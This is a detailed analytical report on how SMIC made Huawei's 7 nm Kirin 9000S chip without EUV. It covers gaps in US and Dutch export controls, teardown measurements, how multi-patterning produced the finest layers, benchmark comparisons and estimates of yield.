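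Chinese-made equipment explains much less of how SMIC kept making 7 nm chips. Industry experts told CSIS that all of China's toolmakers together could not supply even 10% of the types of advanced equipment in a 7 nm factory. *Tech War or Phony War?* (Fuller, 2023) describes Chinese companies' progress by type of machine. Their share of deposition equipment sales to domestic foundries rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022, but mostly at older nodes. Their inspection and measurement equipment, which a factory needs to find out why its chips fail, could do little beyond simple tasks such as checking wafers before processing. No Chinese lithography scanner was in use in mass production. SMIC therefore still depended on foreign equipment in August 2023.

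### Equipment for "28 nm" and the claims of diversion

SMIC also makes 28 nm chips, which the October rule allowed. It has a large and growing number of customers for these chips and was building new capacity to make them. American companies could apply for licences to equip the 28 nm factories. Most of the machines they sold there would also have been useful at 7 nm, so the rule depended on SMIC using them where it had promised to.

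Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) claimed in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that SMIC was breaking such promises. They said that toolmakers sold SMIC almost everything they offered for "28 nm" production, and that SMIC then used many of the machines for 7 nm. They also thought some people at the toolmakers might know this and be ignoring it. They did not identify their sources.

Fuller describes a similar practice, in which SMIC ordered equipment for its older factories even when only its advanced factory in Shanghai could plausibly use it. Separate companies ordered spare parts that the Shanghai factory needed. Fuller suspects that SMIC owned some of these companies, one of which was right beside its Beijing factory. CSIS's sources also described a network of shell companies that hid the real buyer from American exporters.

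Other people in the industry disputed much of this. One of CSIS's sources called illegal diversion of materials and spare parts "rampant". Others said that rumours about whole machines were entirely false, and that where parts had been diverted, third parties were responsible, not American companies. CSIS found no proof for either version and called for an investigation.

The claim that SMIC diverted parts has somewhat more support, because the accounts disagree most about complete machines. Parts are also easier to divert, since a replacement pump or valve can pass through several distributors, while a scanner is very large and needs regular visits from its maker's engineers. Buying equipment for 28 nm and later using it for 7 nm would also be hard to detect from outside, because the order would look normal. Other Chinese chipmakers had built factories that they said would start at 28 nm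 and move to more advanced nodes later.

BIS gave exporters little help in telling these cases apart. Its guidance recommended that they get a statement from the customer about how it would use the goods and check it against other available information. If a distributor had not yet found a customer, the exporter could ask it to promise in writing to follow the rule once it found one. These steps can catch a careless buyer, but a buyer who intends to deceive the exporter can sign the same statements.

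If SMIC deceived its suppliers, it broke US law, but the suppliers may not have, because the rule depends on what the exporter knows. Even if SMIC diverted nothing, it may have broken US law, because the 2020 rule on Huawei required a licence to make HiSilicon's chips on American equipment, no matter when the factory had bought it. CSIS concluded that SMIC appeared to have violated that rule by making the Kirin 9000S.

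### How strictly BIS issued licences

Fuller attributes the Mate 60 Pro chip directly to loose licensing. A source close to American equipment makers told him in September 2023 that BIS was approving licences widely, with little regard for its own technical standards. Patel and colleagues wrote that the US government kept granting licences after SMIC's first 7 nm chip became public.

This seems to contradict CSIS's sources, who said that BIS had denied nearly all applications to supply SMIC's most advanced factories since August 2021. The accounts could both be right if BIS refused applications that named the advanced Shanghai factories but approved similar equipment for SMIC's other sites. In that case, how much the approvals helped 7 nm production depends on how much equipment SMIC moved to the advanced factories, which is disputed.

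The timing of sales also casts doubt on Fuller's conclusion. He reports that Applied Materials and Lam Research, two of the largest American toolmakers, sold less to China for nearly three quarters after October 2022. Large-scale buying resumed only in the third quarter of 2023. Huawei put the phone on sale on 29 August, and an advanced chip takes months to make, test and build into a phone. New machines also take time to install and adjust. Equipment that arrived that summer could help SMIC make more chips later, but it contributed little or nothing to the first phones. The licences that mattered most for those phones were probably those BIS had granted before October 2022.

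### The formula that let immersion scanners through

SMIC needed immersion scanners to print 7 nm chips, and ASML accounts for about 90% of the world's shipments of them, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The US control list already had an entry for advanced lithography machines, 3B001.f. It covered machines that use a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes EUV, and any machine able to print features of 45 nm or less. An immersion scanner can print a half-pitch of 38 nm, so it would seem to meet the 45 nm test.

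But the entry did not use the resolution that a machine actually achieves. Exporters had to calculate it from the Rayleigh formula with k1 fixed at 0.35, which for an immersion scanner gives:

0.35 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 50 nm

By this calculation the scanner did not meet the 45 nm threshold, so exporters did not need a licence under the entry. (Its real resolution of 38 nm corresponds to a k1 of about 0.27.) At a k1 of 0.35, a machine with 193 nm light would need a numerical aperture of 1.5 to reach 45 nm (0.35 × 193 / 45), but immersion in water allows only 1.35. The entry therefore could not cover any immersion scanner that ASML sold, however precise it was.

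Lithos Graphien, a pseudonymous writer with decades of experience in the chip industry, pointed out this mismatch in *Litho World & Commerce*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2023. Lithography engineers know the size of the pattern they want to print and use the formula to work out k1. Officials had instead picked a k1 and treated the result as the machine's resolution.

The gap in 3B001 existed before the October 2022 rule, although Graphien attributes it to that rule and Fuller repeats this. In the rule, BIS added class 3B090 and revised a less restricted class, 3B991, but mistakenly left 3B001 unchanged. The formula was already in use by January 2022, when the Official Journal of the European Union (2022) printed the same 45 nm limit and factor of 0.35 in the EU's control list. The wording in Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A ECCN categories*, a technology distributor's copy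 of the control entries, is nearly identical.

One of Fuller's interviewees alleged that industry insiders had written some of the technical standards so that they would not apply to any existing machine. The interviewee was talking about etching equipment, but Fuller remarks that the lithography standard fits the description too. However, the lithography formula was not written for the October rule, since it was already in the European list. It is not clear from the entry why the original drafters chose 0.35.

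Correcting the US list alone would not have been enough, because ASML builds its scanners in the Netherlands and US rules then covered a foreign-made scanner only if at least 25% of its content was American. The European list mattered more, since the Dutch government applied it to ASML's exports, but it set k1 at 0.35 and so did not require a licence for immersion scanners either.

Even a realistic k1 would not have confined China to chips older than 14 nm. In January 2023 SemiAnalysis worked out which scanners can print wires at a pitch of 64 nm, the finest in TSMC's 16 nm process. With quadruple patterning, the scanner itself has to print a pitch of only 256 nm, or a half-pitch of 128 nm. An older type of machine, with 248 nm light and a numerical aperture of 0.93, could do this at a k1 of:

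128 nm × 0.93 / 248 nm = 0.48

That is far above the physical limit of 0.25, so the exposure would be easy, although the extra patterning steps would cost more. SemiAnalysis concluded that a ban meant to stop 14 nm production from expanding would have to include some of these older machines. Such a ban would also affect many factories that make only ordinary chips.

### The Dutch and Japanese delay

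US officials knew that they needed cooperation from Japan and the Netherlands, and told critics that they were negotiating with both. Meanwhile, they relied on American strength in chipmaking equipment. According to Fuller, Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, argued in October 2022 that American companies had a monopoly on eleven kinds of equipment that an advanced factory could not run without. This argument was strong for factories that China had not yet built, but weaker for SMIC, which had already equipped its advanced factories.

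Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023, more than nine months after the American rule. The Dutch rules, published in June, took effect in September, after the Mate 60 Pro had gone on sale. CSIS notes that Dutch companies could still complete deliveries until 1 January 2024 under licences they already held. Neither country had an equivalent of the U.S. persons rule or the foreign direct product rule, so their companies might also be able to supply China through foreign subsidiaries.

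The Dutch rules used a more realistic k1 of 0.25, which put the calculated resolution of every immersion scanner below 45 nm. In practice, a machine needed a licence only if its overlay, the alignment error between layers, was 1.5 nm or less when the same machine printed both layers. ASML's NXT:1980Di had an overlay of 1.6 nm, so it didn't need one. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC had used an earlier machine of the same series to raise its 7 nm output to more than 100,000 wafers a month. Chinese factories could therefore still buy a scanner suitable for 7 nm after the Dutch rules began, until the US government extended its own controls that autumn.

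Chinese chipmakers used the delay to buy heavily. China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data cited by CSIS. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan. The figures exclude components, spare parts and materials, which mattered most for keeping existing machines running.

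The totals cover all chip factories in China, including those that make memory or older chips, so they do not show how much SMIC bought for its advanced lines. The surge came too late to explain the first Mate 60 Pro processors, but it affected what SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers could make afterwards. Fuller expected China to benefit for about a year from the equipment it bought in 2023, however strictly the three governments enforced their rules.

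## The teardown of September 2023: what was measured and how the chip was made

Huawei did not say who had made the Mate 60 Pro's processor. *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023), a Reuters story in Inquirer Business, reports that the phone's published specifications advertised satellite calls but gave no information on the chip's power. TechInsights examined the chip and told reporters on 4 September that SMIC had made it on its second 7 nm process, N+2. Dimensions made public since then support this, and suggest that SMIC could make the chip's finest layers with the patterning methods TSMC had used in 2018.

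### Opening the phone

TechInsights' vice chair, Hutcheson, writes in *Huawei Strikes Back* that the phone reached the firm's Ottawa laboratory less than a week after it went on sale. The team stripped away the epoxy around the processor to expose the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits.

TechInsights gave the die's area as 107 square millimetres, 2% more than the 105 of the Kirin 9000, the 5 nm processor that TSMC made for Huawei in 2020. The 107 figure leaves out the die's outermost edge. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* gives the dimensions as 10.50 by 10.23 mm up to the seal, a protective ring around the circuits, and 10.66 by 10.39 mm in full, or 111 square millimetres.

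Features a few nanometres wide are too small for an optical microscope. Engineers instead cut a slice thin enough for electrons to pass through, image it with a transmission electron microscope, and measure distances in the image. They need at least two slices, because gates run at right angles to fins and the wires change direction from one layer to the next. STEEL Team and colleagues, who took apart a later SMIC chip, explain that a slice across the fins also cuts the wires in even-numbered layers, while a slice across the gates cuts those in odd-numbered layers.

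TechInsights' first results showed features finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than those of 5 nm chips. The team then measured the gate pitch, the fin pitch and the pitches of the lowest wiring layers, and concluded that the chip belonged in the 7 nm class. TechInsights later published electrical measurements of single transistors from one of the processor's cores.

### Identifying the maker

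The marking on the package, "Hi36A0 GFCV120", was little help in identifying the chip's manufacturer. It resembles markings on Huawei phones from 2020 and 2021 that contained TSMC-made Kirin 9000 series chips, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process*. PhoneArena's *Tipster says 7nm Kirin 9000s made by SMIC is really 5nm Kirin* reported a claim that the new processor was the old TSMC chip.

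The claim had some basis, since Huawei had stockpiled chips before TSMC cut it off. Huawei later sold a laptop with a 5 nm processor, the Kirin 9006C, that some people took for a new SMIC product. Tech Wire Asia's *Huawei* reported that TechInsights had found it was made by TSMC. The chip had the same wiring layers and process as the Kirin 9000 and had been packaged in the 35th week of 2020.

The same test shows that the Mate 60 Pro's processor, by contrast, is not a relabelled TSMC 5 nm chip. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* measured an Apple chip made on that process and found a gate pitch of 51 nm and standard cells 210 nm high. The Kirin 9000S has a gate pitch of 63 nm and cells 252 nm high. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* reports that the two Kirin chips also have different floorplans, and that the newer one has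 processor and graphics cores that Huawei designed itself.

The Kirin 9000S has far finer features than TSMC's 16 nm process, which is in the same class as SMIC's 14 nm. WikiChip Fuse lists the TSMC process with a gate pitch of 90 nm and a metal pitch of 64 nm. This counts against the suspicion of some experts, mentioned in HotHardware's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro With Kirin 9000S Tested*, that the chip might really be 14 nm.

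A chip's dimensions can rule out a process, but they were not enough to identify SMIC as the manufacturer. Foundries put their own marks on a die, such as the patterns scanners use for alignment, and tend to reuse these marks and other layout habits across products. TechInsights had already taken apart SMIC's 14 nm and N+1 chips, so it could compare the new die with them. Hutcheson writes that certain features of the new die had "the fingerprints of SMIC's manufacturing process", although TechInsights' announcement did not list those features.

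TechInsights assigned a later Huawei processor, the Kirin 9020, to N+2 because its smallest features, wiring layers and critical dimensions matched those of the Kirin 9000S, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Kirin 9020 Continues to Use SMIC 7nm Process*. In September 2023 there was no earlier N+2 chip to compare the Kirin 9000S with. Hutcheson explains that TechInsights chose the name N+2 because the cells were shorter and smaller than in N+1, so the label was also an inference.

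The French firm Yole Group took the chip apart separately, using X-ray scans, electron microscopes and a method that identifies materials by the X-rays they emit. Yole Group's *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro* confirms that the chip was made differently from the Kirin 9000, but says only that Yole "assumed" it was made with SMIC's N+2 process. The evidence that the chip was not made with TSMC's 5 nm process is therefore very strong. Identifying SMIC as the maker depends more on TechInsights' collection of earlier SMIC chips, though no other Chinese foundry was known to have a process this fine.

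### The dimensions of N+2

TechInsights sells its detailed measurements, but most of the main ones can be worked out from figures that STEEL Team and colleagues published in 2026. They give the dimensions of SMIC's next process, N+3, and how much each shrank from N+2. N+3's gate pitch is 57 nm, 9.5% less than N+2's, so N+2's was 63 nm. The same method gives 40 nm for N+2's lowest wiring layer (M0) and 42 nm for the next two (M1 and M2). They state directly that the fourth layer (M3) stayed at 44 nm and that N+2's standard cells were 252 nm high.

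The fin pitch comes from a weaker source, *Chinese semiconductor industry*, in which huemens and hvpc discussed TechInsights' report on an online defence forum. hvpc copied out four of the report's figures: a fin pitch of 33 nm, a gate pitch of 63 nm, an M2 pitch of 42 nm and a cell height of 252 nm. The last three match the figures from STEEL Team and colleagues, so hvpc probably copied the fin pitch correctly too. But the 2026 figures for N+2 may also come from TechInsights, so the match doesn't amount to two independent measurements.

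The measurements are consistent with each other. The cell has room for six M2 wires, which at a pitch of 42 nm matches its height of 252 nm. SMIC also fits three M1 wires into the space of two gates, so the M1 pitch is two thirds of the 63 nm gate pitch, or 42 nm.

| | SMIC N+2 | TSMC's first 7 nm process |
|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 33 nm | 30 nm |
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm |
| Wiring pitch, M0 | 40 nm | 40 nm |
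| Wiring pitch, M1 and M2 | 42 nm | 40 nm |
| Wiring pitch, M3 | 44 nm | 40 nm |
| Height of the densest standard cell | 252 nm | 240 nm |
| Gap between neighbouring cells | Single break | Double break |
| Transistors per square millimetre (calculated) | About 93 million | About 91 million |

The TSMC pitches in the table come from WikiChip Fuse. STEEL Team and colleagues write that TSMC's fin pitch is usually given as 33 nm, which would make it the same in both processes. They also measured an M1 pitch of 57 nm, one wire per gate, on TSMC's N6, a later version of its 7 nm process. The 40 nm in the table is the smallest pitch the design rules allow.

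The density needs explaining, because SMIC's pitches are equal or larger in every row and yet its transistors come out slightly denser. Analysts calculate density from two common circuits: a NAND gate, which is a simple logic circuit of 4 transistors, and a scan flip-flop, which stores one bit and has about 32. They divide each circuit's transistors by its area and take a weighted average:

density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors / NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors / flip-flop area)

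Each circuit is one cell high, and its width is a whole number of gate pitches. Some of that width isolates the circuit from its neighbour. TSMC's first 7 nm process used a double diffusion break, in which two dummy gates separate the cells. N+2 uses a single break, where an insulator cuts through the fins, and this saves one gate pitch per cell. By Angstronomics' rule of thumb, a NAND gate is then 3 gate pitches wide instead of 4, and a flip-flop 19 instead of 20. For N+2 this gives:

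0.6 × 4 / (3 × 63 × 252) + 0.4 × 32 / (19 × 63 × 252) ≈ 0.0000928 per square nanometre

SMIC's transistor density is about 93 million per square millimetre, close to TSMC's, because two differences in cell size nearly cancel out. SMIC's NAND gate is about 13% smaller than TSMC's because it saves a quarter of its width. Its flip-flop is about 10% larger because it saves only one gate pitch out of 20, which doesn't make up for SMIC's wider spacing.

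The forum post's estimate of N+2's density, up to 104 million transistors per square millimetre, is too high for the dimensions listed in the post. It is based on an assumed gain of about 15% over N+1. But the post lists the same gate pitch and the same kind of diffusion break for both processes, and N+2's cells are only 4.5% shorter, so the gain should be about 5%. The formula for calculating density from these dimensions is reliable enough to prefer here, since it also reproduces the density that STEEL Team and colleagues give for SMIC's next process.

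Whether N+2 counts as a 7 nm process depends on the measure. TSMC's 10 nm process has a fin pitch of 36 nm, a gate pitch of 66 nm and a metal pitch of 42 nm, so N+2 falls between TSMC's 10 nm and 7 nm processes by pitch. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, had already asked whether N+1 was really a relaxed 10 nm process, and concluded that it was not that simple. N+2 equals TSMC's original 7 nm process in density, which is why Patel and colleagues called it "a true 7nm process".

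Losing access to TSMC's 5 nm process left Huawei with perhaps a third fewer transistors on a die of almost the same size. At 93 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 107 square millimetres would hold about 10 billion, while the forum post gives 15.3 billion for the Kirin 9000. The estimate is rough because a real chip also contains memory and analogue circuits, but Angstronomics found that the average density of phone processors has usually stayed close to the calculated figure. Huawei seems to have saved some transistors on the part of the chip that runs AI software. The Kirin 9000 had two large AI cores and a small one, while its successors on N+2 had one of each.

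### Which layers needed extra patterning

An immersion scanner can reach a pitch of about 76 nm with one exposure, 38 nm with double patterning and 19 nm with quadruple patterning. Comparing these limits with N+2's pitches shows the simplest method that could have produced each layer. The last column of the table gives k1 from the Rayleigh formula. The exposure gets harder as k1 approaches 0.25.

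| Layer in N+2 | Pitch | Simplest method (inferred) | Pitch the scanner prints | k1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 33 nm | Quadruple patterning | 132 nm | 0.46 |
| Gates | 63 nm | Double patterning | 126 nm | 0.44 |
| M0 | 40 nm | Double patterning | 80 nm | 0.28 |
| M1 and M2 | 42 nm | Double patterning | 84 nm | 0.29 |
| M3 | 44 nm | Double patterning | 88 nm | 0.31 |

TSMC used these methods for the same layers, and none of SMIC's exposures is harder than TSMC's hardest. Like TSMC, SMIC kept the pitch of its lowest wires just above the smallest that double patterning can print. The higher wiring layers are coarser, and SMIC could probably print most or all of them with single exposures. The top two, with pitches of 1,920 and 4,600 nm, need no advanced equipment.

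The pitch shows how many times SMIC had to divide the pattern, but not which technique it used. It could have made 42 nm wires with spacers (SADP) or with two separate exposures (LELE). Cross-sections offer some further evidence because spacers leave small, regular errors: double patterning tends to produce two alternating line widths or gaps, and quadruple patterning a sequence that repeats every four lines. From such clues, STEEL Team and colleagues concluded that SMIC used SAQP for the fins and SADP for the M1 and M2 wires in the process that followed N+2. SMIC probably made the same layers in N+2 the same way, since the pitches are similar and a foundry has little reason to change a method that works.

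### Making the fins

The sequence below applies SAQP to a fin pitch of 33 nm. SMIC has not published its recipe, so the mandrel and film widths are examples chosen to give evenly spaced fins.

1. The factory coats the silicon with several films that will serve as stencils. A scanner prints mandrels 132 nm apart, and an etch trims each one to a width of 41 nm.
2. The factory deposits a film 25 nm thick, etches it until only the walls on the sides of the mandrels remain, and dissolves the mandrels. The walls are 66 nm apart.
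3. It etches the pattern of the walls into the film below. This creates a second set of mandrels, each 25 nm wide.
4. It repeats the spacer step with a film 8 nm thick. The new walls are 33 nm apart.
5. It etches the exposed silicon. Thin upright strips remain under the walls, and these are the fins.
6. It uses further masks to remove the fins that the circuit does not need, either before or after the silicon etch.
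7. It fills the gaps with an insulator and etches the insulator back, so that the upper part of each fin stands free for the gate to wrap around.

The exposure in the first step is easy, since even an older scanner without water between lens and wafer could in principle print a pitch of 132 nm. The films and etches that follow are difficult. If the first mandrels come out 43 nm wide instead of 41, the spacing between fins becomes a repeating sequence of 33, 35, 33 and 31 nm. The fins are also delicate. Those in TSMC's process are 6 nm wide and 52 nm tall.

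The sixth step removes a large share of the fins. TSMC's 240 nm cell is eight fin pitches tall but uses only four fins, two for each of the two types of transistor. SMIC's cell is probably similar, but its 252 nm height is not a whole multiple of the 33 nm fin pitch. Either the fins are not evenly spaced across the cell, or the true average pitch is nearer 31.5 nm, which would fit exactly eight times. Either way, the fins require quadruple patterning.

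### Making a wiring layer

For wires, the factory cuts trenches into an insulator and fills them with copper. Hutcheson reports that the Kirin 9000S has several layers of "dual-damascene" copper, which means that the factory fills each wire and the vertical connections below it in one step. The M2 layer, at 42 nm, would go roughly as follows if SMIC used SADP:

1. The factory deposits the insulator and a set of stencil films. A scanner prints mandrels 84 nm apart, and an etch trims them to 21 nm.
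2. The factory adds walls 21 nm thick and dissolves the mandrels. This leaves walls and gaps of equal width.
3. It prints a second mask that covers the gaps wherever a wire has to end.
4. It etches trenches through the gaps that are still open. With separate masks, it also etches holes down to the wires below.
5. It lines the trenches and holes with a thin barrier that keeps copper from spreading into the insulator, fills them with copper and polishes the surface flat.

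Here the walls mark the insulation and the gaps become the wires. An error in the width of the mandrels therefore changes the width of the wires instead of their separation. If the mandrels are 2 nm too wide, the wires alternate between 23 nm and 19 nm wide, and the narrow ones carry current less well.

The exposure for the wires is harder than the one for the fins, because its 84 nm pitch is close to the 76 nm limit of immersion scanners. Scanners that work without water can't print a pitch below about 96 nm, so the wires are the best evidence in the chip that SMIC used immersion scanners.

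The Kirin 9000S has 13 wiring layers, 12 of copper and one of aluminium. Patel and colleagues estimate that the whole process has more than 60 lithography layers, of which about 40 are critical, meaning they need the better scanners. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* lists hundreds of manufacturing steps. James writes in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that production takes longer without EUV and probably yields fewer good chips.

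### What the chip contains

TechInsights considered the chip's memory a more important advance than its pitches. *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes N+2 as the most advanced process without EUV that the company had found a Chinese foundry using commercially to make a complete system on a chip, including blocks of SRAM. The N+1 mining chip had contained little SRAM. But STEEL Team and colleagues found that N+2's memory cells were unusually large for a 7 nm-class process.

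The processor has eight cores: one large core at 2.62 GHz, three medium ones at 2.15 GHz and four small ones at 1.5 GHz. Huawei designed the large and medium cores, which it calls TaiShan, and the Maleoon 910 graphics processor. It licensed the small Cortex-A510 cores from the British company Arm.

Like the Kirin 9000, the chip includes a 5G modem, whereas Apple still used a separate modem chip at the time. Huawei did not mention 5G when it launched the phone. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro ALN-AL00 Smartphone* reports that the phone passed a 5G test, though it may support 5G only within China.

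TechInsights' *SK hynix Powers Huawei Mate 60 Pro* (2023) found that the phone's memory chips, both the DRAM (working memory) and the 176-layer flash (storage), came from the South Korean company SK Hynix. The DRAM had first appeared in a Lenovo phone in 2021, and Huawei had used it in two other phones earlier in 2023. BIS had restricted sales of chips like these to Huawei since August 2020. The parts don't show whether Huawei bought them before then or obtained them later through other companies, though an earlier purchase is unlikely for the DRAM, since it was first seen in 2021.

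### Performance

Patel and colleagues judged the Kirin 9000S to be on par with Qualcomm phone chips that were one to two years old, the Snapdragon 888 and the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1. They wrote that it would have been near the front of the field in 2021. More detailed tests by a Chinese reviewer, which Gizchina's *Kirin 9000S CPU-GPU Performance Breakdown* (2023) summarises, support this only in part:

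- The large core was slower than the one in the Snapdragon 888 and used about 1 watt more.
- The medium cores were slightly behind those of the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 in both speed and efficiency.
- The processor cores as a whole were more efficient than the Snapdragon 888's but less efficient than those of the older Snapdragon 865 and of the Kirin 9000.
- The graphics processor was about as fast and as efficient as the Snapdragon 888's, but less efficient than those of the Kirin 9000 and the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1.

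The comparison with the Snapdragon 865 is unflattering because the 865 is also a 7 nm chip and was in phones by 2020. With all cores working, the Huawei phone drew nearly 13 watts. Part of the chip's speed came from letting each of Huawei's own cores run two tasks at once, which raised performance by 21.8% and power consumption by 24.2%.

The new chip had mixed results against the Kirin 9000 in games. In one game, the new chip ran at 52 frames per second on 7.0 watts and the old one at 54 on 5.8 watts, so the new chip produced about a fifth fewer frames for the same energy. In another, it was slightly faster and used less power. Gizchina points out that some games were not yet optimised for the new chip. PhoneArena's *Huawei's 2020 Kirin 9000 outperforms the new Kirin 9000s in head-to-head battle* reported other tests in which the new processor cores were slightly faster than the old ones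 but the graphics were much slower.

HotHardware's results were worse. In two general tests, the Mate 60 Pro finished behind a three-year-old Samsung phone with a Snapdragon 865. In one graphics test it tied with a Snapdragon 888 phone, and in a second it fell behind another phone with that chip. HotHardware also found little sign that Huawei had optimised the chip for AI software, so software may explain some of the gap.

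Most of these tests place the chip between the Snapdragon 865 and the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimated that it was two to three years behind the flagship chips that Qualcomm and its competitor MediaTek were about to launch. Hutcheson put it two to two and a half generations behind Apple and Samsung.

None of these comparisons separates SMIC's manufacturing from Huawei's design, because a chip's performance depends on both. The four small cores allow a fairer test of the manufacturing, since Qualcomm used the same Arm A510 design in the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, which Samsung made on its 4LPX process. Patel and colleagues reported that the cores in the two chips were effectively equal in performance and power consumption. They called this their most shocking finding and concluded that N+2 was better than most people in the West realised. Gizchina reported that Huawei's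 cores were slightly more efficient.

Samsung's process makes the result less surprising. Angstronomics wrote in 2022 that another version of Samsung's 4 nm technology nearly matched TSMC's 5 nm in density but was only slightly better than Samsung's own 7 nm-class process in speed and power. Matching Samsung's 4 nm process therefore suggests that N+2 performs like a good 7 nm process, not that SMIC had reached the level of TSMC's 4 nm. Small cores are also an easy test because they run slowly and at low voltage, while the weaknesses of a process show most at high speed. Huawei's large core did use too much power, but the two chips' large cores have different designs, so SMIC's process may not be the cause.

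### The limits of a teardown

The resist, mandrels and spacers used to make a chip are gone from the finished product, so engineers have to infer the steps that used them. TechInsights' list of process steps is therefore a reconstruction. For the fuller version, *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow (Full) Analysis*, the firm used 3D simulation software to model how the steps build up the chip's structure. A simulation can show that a sequence of steps would work, but another sequence might produce the same structure.

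The machines are harder to identify. STEEL Team and colleagues write that their cross-sections can distinguish double from quadruple patterning but cannot show the wavelength of the light. A single EUV exposure could also have printed wires at a pitch of 42 nm. The conclusion that SMIC worked without EUV rests mainly on ASML never having delivered an EUV machine to China, and the chip's dimensions are consistent with that conclusion. Images also cannot show which immersion scanner SMIC used. The models differ a great deal in overlay and speed, and Hutcheson calls it a key mistake to believe that all DUV systems are the same.

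Analysts can use the marks on a package to date a chip, as with the Kirin 9006C, but not to determine the age of the scanner that printed it, or when and from whom SMIC bought the scanner.

A teardown also cannot directly measure yield, because chips that fail their tests never reach a phone. Patel and colleagues tried to infer the yield from how clean the structures looked in TechInsights' images, but a sharp picture of a few transistors cannot show how many other dies on the wafer had defects. Yole Group had to include "hypotheses" about yield when it estimated the chip's manufacturing cost from its teardown.

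The phone in Ottawa showed that SMIC had made enough working processors for Huawei to begin selling a flagship phone, but not whether SMIC could supply thousands a month or millions.

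## Yield, cost and volume: could SMIC make the chip at scale?

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China when Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale. Three weeks later, on 19 September 2023, Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman, raised the phone at a hearing. She said the news had upset her, but "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale", according to the official transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Chips on the Table* (2024). The Standard's *US seeks tighter clamp after Huawei jolt* reported that in October she told a Senate committee the reports of a breakthrough were "incredibly disturbing" and asked for more resources for enforcement.

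Other officials in her department questioned the chip's yield. Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, told a House panel that the chip's performance and yields might not match the market for the phone, according to Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, called SMIC's process "low-yield" at a hearing on 21 March 2024. He added that SMIC's tools, bought before the controls began, would "ossify over time", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker SMIC ‘potentially’ broke US law*. When McCaul asked whether SMIC had violated export rules, Estevez answered "Potentially, yes" but would not say whether BIS was investigating, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC Potentially Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says* (2024).

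None of the three officials gave a number, and Raimondo did not say how many chips would count as "at scale". A low yield also does not rule out large-scale production, because a factory that ruins half its chips can still supply millions of phones if it processes enough wafers.

### Estimates of the yield

Estimates of N+2's yield range from 10% to more than 80%, and none comes from SMIC or Huawei. The 10% figure circulated among commentators in September 2023. Patel and colleagues don't say who proposed it, and dismiss it as nonsense meant to play down the chip.

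Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC's yield was roughly 50%. CSIS gives a yield of 76% for TSMC's early 7 nm production in 2017, before TSMC used EUV. CSIS expected SMIC to improve with practice and better scanners, but thought the company might never match what TSMC achieved with EUV.

Patel and colleagues thought the yield was already good. Their sources in China had made "a few soft remarks" to that effect, and the defect density (D0) was allegedly about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, about twice that of TSMC's 5 nm and 6 nm processes. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that this is hearsay.

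Press reports in early 2024 were more pessimistic. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* cited a February Financial Times report that SMIC's 7 nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's. The same month, Potkin and Zhu reported in *Exclusive-AI chip demand forces Huawei to slow smartphone production* that two people had told Reuters a low yield was holding back output at the facility that made Huawei's phone and AI chips.

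LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* quotes two more estimates, both from 2025. Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, wrote after checking with suppliers that the yield had been under 40% in late 2023 and had since risen to 60–70%. Sam Wang, a consultant, modelled three Huawei chips of different sizes and got yields between 25% and 46%.

### From defect density to yield

To compare a defect density with a yield, one has to know the size of the chip. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the share of chips without any is:

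yield = exp(−area × D0)

This is the Poisson model. The Kirin 9000S has an area of 1.07 square centimetres, so at a D0 of 0.14 the average chip has 1.07 × 0.14 ≈ 0.15 defects. The predicted yield is exp(−0.15) ≈ 0.86, or 86%.

The same calculation can give D0 from a yield. A yield of 50% implies a D0 of 0.693 / 1.07 ≈ 0.65, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The table shows the D0 implied by each of the other estimates. The Financial Times gave its figure relative to TSMC's yield, which would be about 93% for a chip of this size if TSMC's D0 is half of 0.14. A third of that is 31%.

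| Estimate | Basis | Yield of the phone chip | D0 if defects cause all the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentators, September 2023 | Unknown | 10% | 2.2 |
| Financial Times, February 2024, in Tom's Hardware | Not stated | Under 31% | Above 1.1 |
| TD Cowen for late 2023, in LaPedus | Checks with suppliers | Under 40% | Above 0.86 |
| Wang, 2025, in LaPedus | Model | 46% | 0.73 |
| CSIS | Industry sources | About 50% | 0.65 |
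| TD Cowen for 2025, in LaPedus | Checks with suppliers | 60% to 70% | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| Patel and colleagues | Remarks from sources in China | 86% (calculated) | 0.14 |

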